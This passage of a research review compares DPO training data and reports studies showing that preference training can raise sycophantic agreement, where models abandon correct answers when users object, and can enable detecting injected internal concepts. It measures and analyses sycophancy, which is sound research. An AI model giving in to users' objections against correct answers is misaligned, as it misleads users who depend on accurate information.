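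The exception is OLMo 2 1B SFT, which gained a lot from judged data and nothing from the average pair. Its rejected responses may have been too good. OLMo 2 1B SFT scores 51.9% on GSM8K. The rejected responses in two of the pairs came from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the finished version of the same model, which scores 67.5%, and those in a third came from Gemma 2 9B, which scores 79.5%. All three pairs lowered the model's average score, while both pairs with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B raised it slightly. Geng and colleagues also saw harm when the rejected responses came from models far stronger than the trained one. Other trained models don't show this pattern. Qwen2 1.5B and Qwen1.5 4B did best when the chosen responses came from OLMo 2 32B and the rejected ones from OLMo 2 1B.

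The choice of benchmarks also matters. LC-AE2 accounted for over a third of Geng and colleagues' average gain with their best weak data, and Curci and colleagues used no comparable open-ended test. The three sets of results agree more closely on instruction-following, since generator pairs also trailed judged data on IFEval in Geng and colleagues' work and in *Olmo 3*.

The final Olmo 3 models fit this pattern on IFBench, a benchmark of instruction types that the developers had not trained on. Olmo 3 Think used only generator pairs for DPO, and its IFBench score fell from 30.0 to 28.3 at 7B and from 37.0 to 34.4 at 32B. Olmo 3 Instruct used both kinds of data, and its score rose from 27.4 to 29.3 at 7B and from 29.7 to 36.3 at 32B. The two versions differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

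Tuning could explain some of the rest. Geng and colleagues tuned the number of pairs, while Curci and colleagues fixed the number of steps. The very low learning rates that worked best for their generator pairs avoid damaging the model but also limit what it can learn, which may be why so many of the results are close to zero.

### More sycophancy from neutral data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic agreement, a habit harder to see than bullet points. A model shows this habit if it answers a question correctly but changes to a wrong answer when the user objects. The researchers tested for it with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study could answer. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself."

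Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the rate. To find out which data was responsible, Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on each half of the DPO data separately. The judged pairs raised the rate to 21.1%. The generator pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, raised it to 38.1%.

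The comparison is cleaner for Tülu 3 8B because both DPO runs used the same prompts. DPO on the model's original judged data lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, while DPO on responses from the two Qwen3 models raised it to 27.0%.

Qwen3-32B itself gives in only 13.6% of the time, so DPO took the trained Olmo model far beyond the model that wrote the chosen responses. Qwen3-0.6B gives in 0.6% of the time, 22.5 times less often than Qwen3-32B. Blank and colleagues suspected that this ratio mattered and tested it with 15 more datasets from other generator pairs. The logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate. These are some of the results, all starting from the SFT model's 12.5%:

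| Chosen and rejected responses from | Chosen generator (%) | Rejected generator (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

OLMo 2 7B gives in more than three times as often as Qwen3-32B, yet training with its responses as the chosen ones produced a much less sycophantic model, because the rejected responses also came from a fairly sycophantic model. Here the contrast between chosen and rejected responses clearly mattered more than how sycophantic the chosen generator was.

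The last two rows don't fit the explanation. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, but preferring its responses doubled the trained model's sycophancy rate, and the reverse preference halved it. Some other difference between larger and smaller models must also contribute. Most of the pairs come from the Qwen3 family, where size and sycophancy usually go together, so the correlation can't fully separate their effects.

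The data contains almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations of more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. A language-model judge found that chosen and rejected responses agreed with the user about equally often (5.9% and 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the rejected one almost 90% of the time, so the pairs, taken individually, teach a model to correct its user.

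Filtering the data did not reduce sycophancy either. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs in which the difference between the two responses most closely matched the internal change that DPO had caused in the model. Training on random subsets of the generator pairs gave sycophancy rates of 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. The signal appears to be weak in each pair and spread across the whole dataset, as one would expect of a habit that distinguishes two generators.

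In the control, SFT on the chosen responses from the full DPO dataset raised the rate to 21.3%. This increase was 46% of the increase under DPO, so imitation reproduces less than half of the effect. KTO, SimPO and four other methods that use both good and bad responses all reached 32% or more, although with two of them the model gave no readable answer in over a quarter of the tests.

The rise was limited to objections that named no alternative. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 7B gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. On Tülu 3 8B, DPO on the Qwen3 pairs lowered this rate from 71.4% to 59.7%. Qwen3-0.6B gave in to such proposals 59.1% of the time, so its 0.6% rate on objections that named no alternative doesn't show that it resists pressure from users. It may just repeat its last answer unless the user supplies another. If so, using its responses as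 the rejected ones could teach the trained model only to avoid repeating itself, rather than to please the user more generally.

### Detecting an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has the most complete set of controls, though for an unusual behaviour. The researchers take a model's pattern of internal activity for a word such as "bread" and add it to the model's activity while it processes an unrelated prompt, which asks whether it detects an injected thought. In control trials they add nothing. Their score is the detection rate with an injection minus the false alarm rate without one, so a model that can't tell the difference scores zero.

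Olmo 3.1 32B scored −11.5 after SFT, meaning it claimed to detect a thought more often when there was none than when there was one. After DPO it scored +9.8. To learn which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers trained the SFT model on 5,000 random pairs from the Olmo 3 Instruct data, changing the loss or the labels. This data mixes generator pairs with judged pairs, so the experiment is about contrast in general. The last column gives the share of injections that the model detected and named correctly.

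| Training on the same 5,000 pairs | Detections minus false alarms | Detected and named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | −11.5 ± 2.4 | 1.7 |
| DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 | 7.0 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Another contrastive loss | +14.3 ± 1.6 | 6.8 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 ± 2.8 | 3.6 |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 ± 3.2 | 1.0 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | −13.5 ± 3.6 | 4.6 |
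| SFT on the chosen responses, with a KL penalty | −15.6 ± 3.6 | 4.8 |
| SFT on the rejected responses | −16.2 ± 3.6 | 4.6 |

Only contrastive training with the correct labels produced a model that could tell injections from control trials. SFT on the same data gave almost the same result whether it used the chosen or the rejected responses, so the quality of the imitated text made no clear difference. Adding a KL penalty didn't make SFT work, and DPO worked without the reference model, so DPO's advantage doesn't come from staying near the reference.

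As with sycophancy, no single part of the data was essential. Removing any one of eight subject areas left a score between +8.3 and +14.2, and training on a single area gave between +3.8 and +14.9.

The result depends on $\beta$. DPO scored +5.8 at $\beta=0.01$ and −0.3 at $\beta=0.5$, so a poor choice removes the effect as thoroughly as shuffled labels do. The researchers don't describe a similar search over settings for SFT. They trace the ability to internal features that favour the answer "No" by default and that an injection suppresses, but they don't explain how preference training creates those features. They caution that the task is highly artificial and that their results are not evidence of consciousness.

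### How much depends on which response is chosen

The reversed labels allow the same calculation as for the right and wrong answers in *Decomposing the Delta*. Correct labels raised the detection score by 25.9 points and reversed labels lowered it by 10.3, so 18.1 points depend on the direction of the preference and 7.8 do not. For sycophancy, the Qwen3 pairs raised the rate by 25.6 points and the reversed pairs lowered it by 11.9, so 18.8 points depend on the direction and 6.9 do not.

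Direction accounts for roughly 70% of the effect in both cases, but for at most 30% of the mathematics gain from right and wrong answers. For detection, the shuffled labels give a lower estimate of direction's share, a little over half, because they raised the score by 12.1 points without any consistent preference.

The sycophancy estimate is limited because a rate of 12.5% can't fall by more than 12.5 points. The model with reversed labels also got much worse in general, with its MMLU accuracy dropping from 56.3% to 39.3%, and its low sycophancy rate may partly reflect that damage. A run with shuffled labels would have helped here too.

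These controls show that DPO can change a model in ways that SFT on the same chosen responses, at the settings tested, reproduces only partly or not at all. The behaviours were practically absent from the training text, so DPO must have produced them through features they share with the differences between chosen and rejected responses. Curci and colleagues did not test SFT on the chosen responses or DPO with shuffled labels. Their models learned less from generator pairs than from judged data, but the role of style in that shortfall still needs to be tested directly.
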